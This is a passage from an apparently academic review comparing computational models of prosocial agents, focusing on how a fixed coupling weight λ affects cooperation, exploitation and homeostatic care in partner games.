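Albarracin and colleagues gave the partner a choice and showed that a weight that makes an agent help a dependent partner may be too low to sustain cooperation with a capable one, while a higher weight can leave the agent defenceless against exploitation. The food-sharing studies could not have revealed this problem because their Partner cannot take advantage of the Possessor. Yoshida and Man's field task could not have revealed it either, because although either agent might repay a rescue, both always have the same coupling weight.

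Albarracin and colleagues also extended the contrast between knowing about a partner and valuing its outcomes to agents that infer what their partner is like from its behaviour and choose actions by a different method. This adds less independent support than it may seem to, because they expect the same separation in any system that predicts a partner with one component and weights the partner's outcomes with another. Their selfish agents were also built with no reason to cooperate when looking one step ahead.

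The model is of little use for studying homeostatic coupling in particular. G_other is a separate term for the partner's payoff, which is the kind of welfare term that Sanyal wanted to distinguish from his coupling. A partner's losses do not disturb any internal state of the agent. The agent also has no bodily need for points. It can earn nothing for 100 rounds and still play the next one just as well, whereas a Possessor that gave away every meal would starve. Exploitation in the game therefore has no natural end, and the agent never has to weigh its partner's gain against its own survival.

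The experimenters also set λ by hand and kept it constant, so the model cannot explain how one agent comes to value another's outcomes. Albarracin and colleagues acknowledge this and point to accounts in which care depends on an agent having homeostatic needs of its own, including those of Christov-Moore and colleagues. They report working on agents whose λ varies with their own resources. Such an agent might stop giving once exploitation left it short of resources, which would protect it without requiring it to judge its partner's motives. But it might also stop helping an honest partner whenever food ran low for both.
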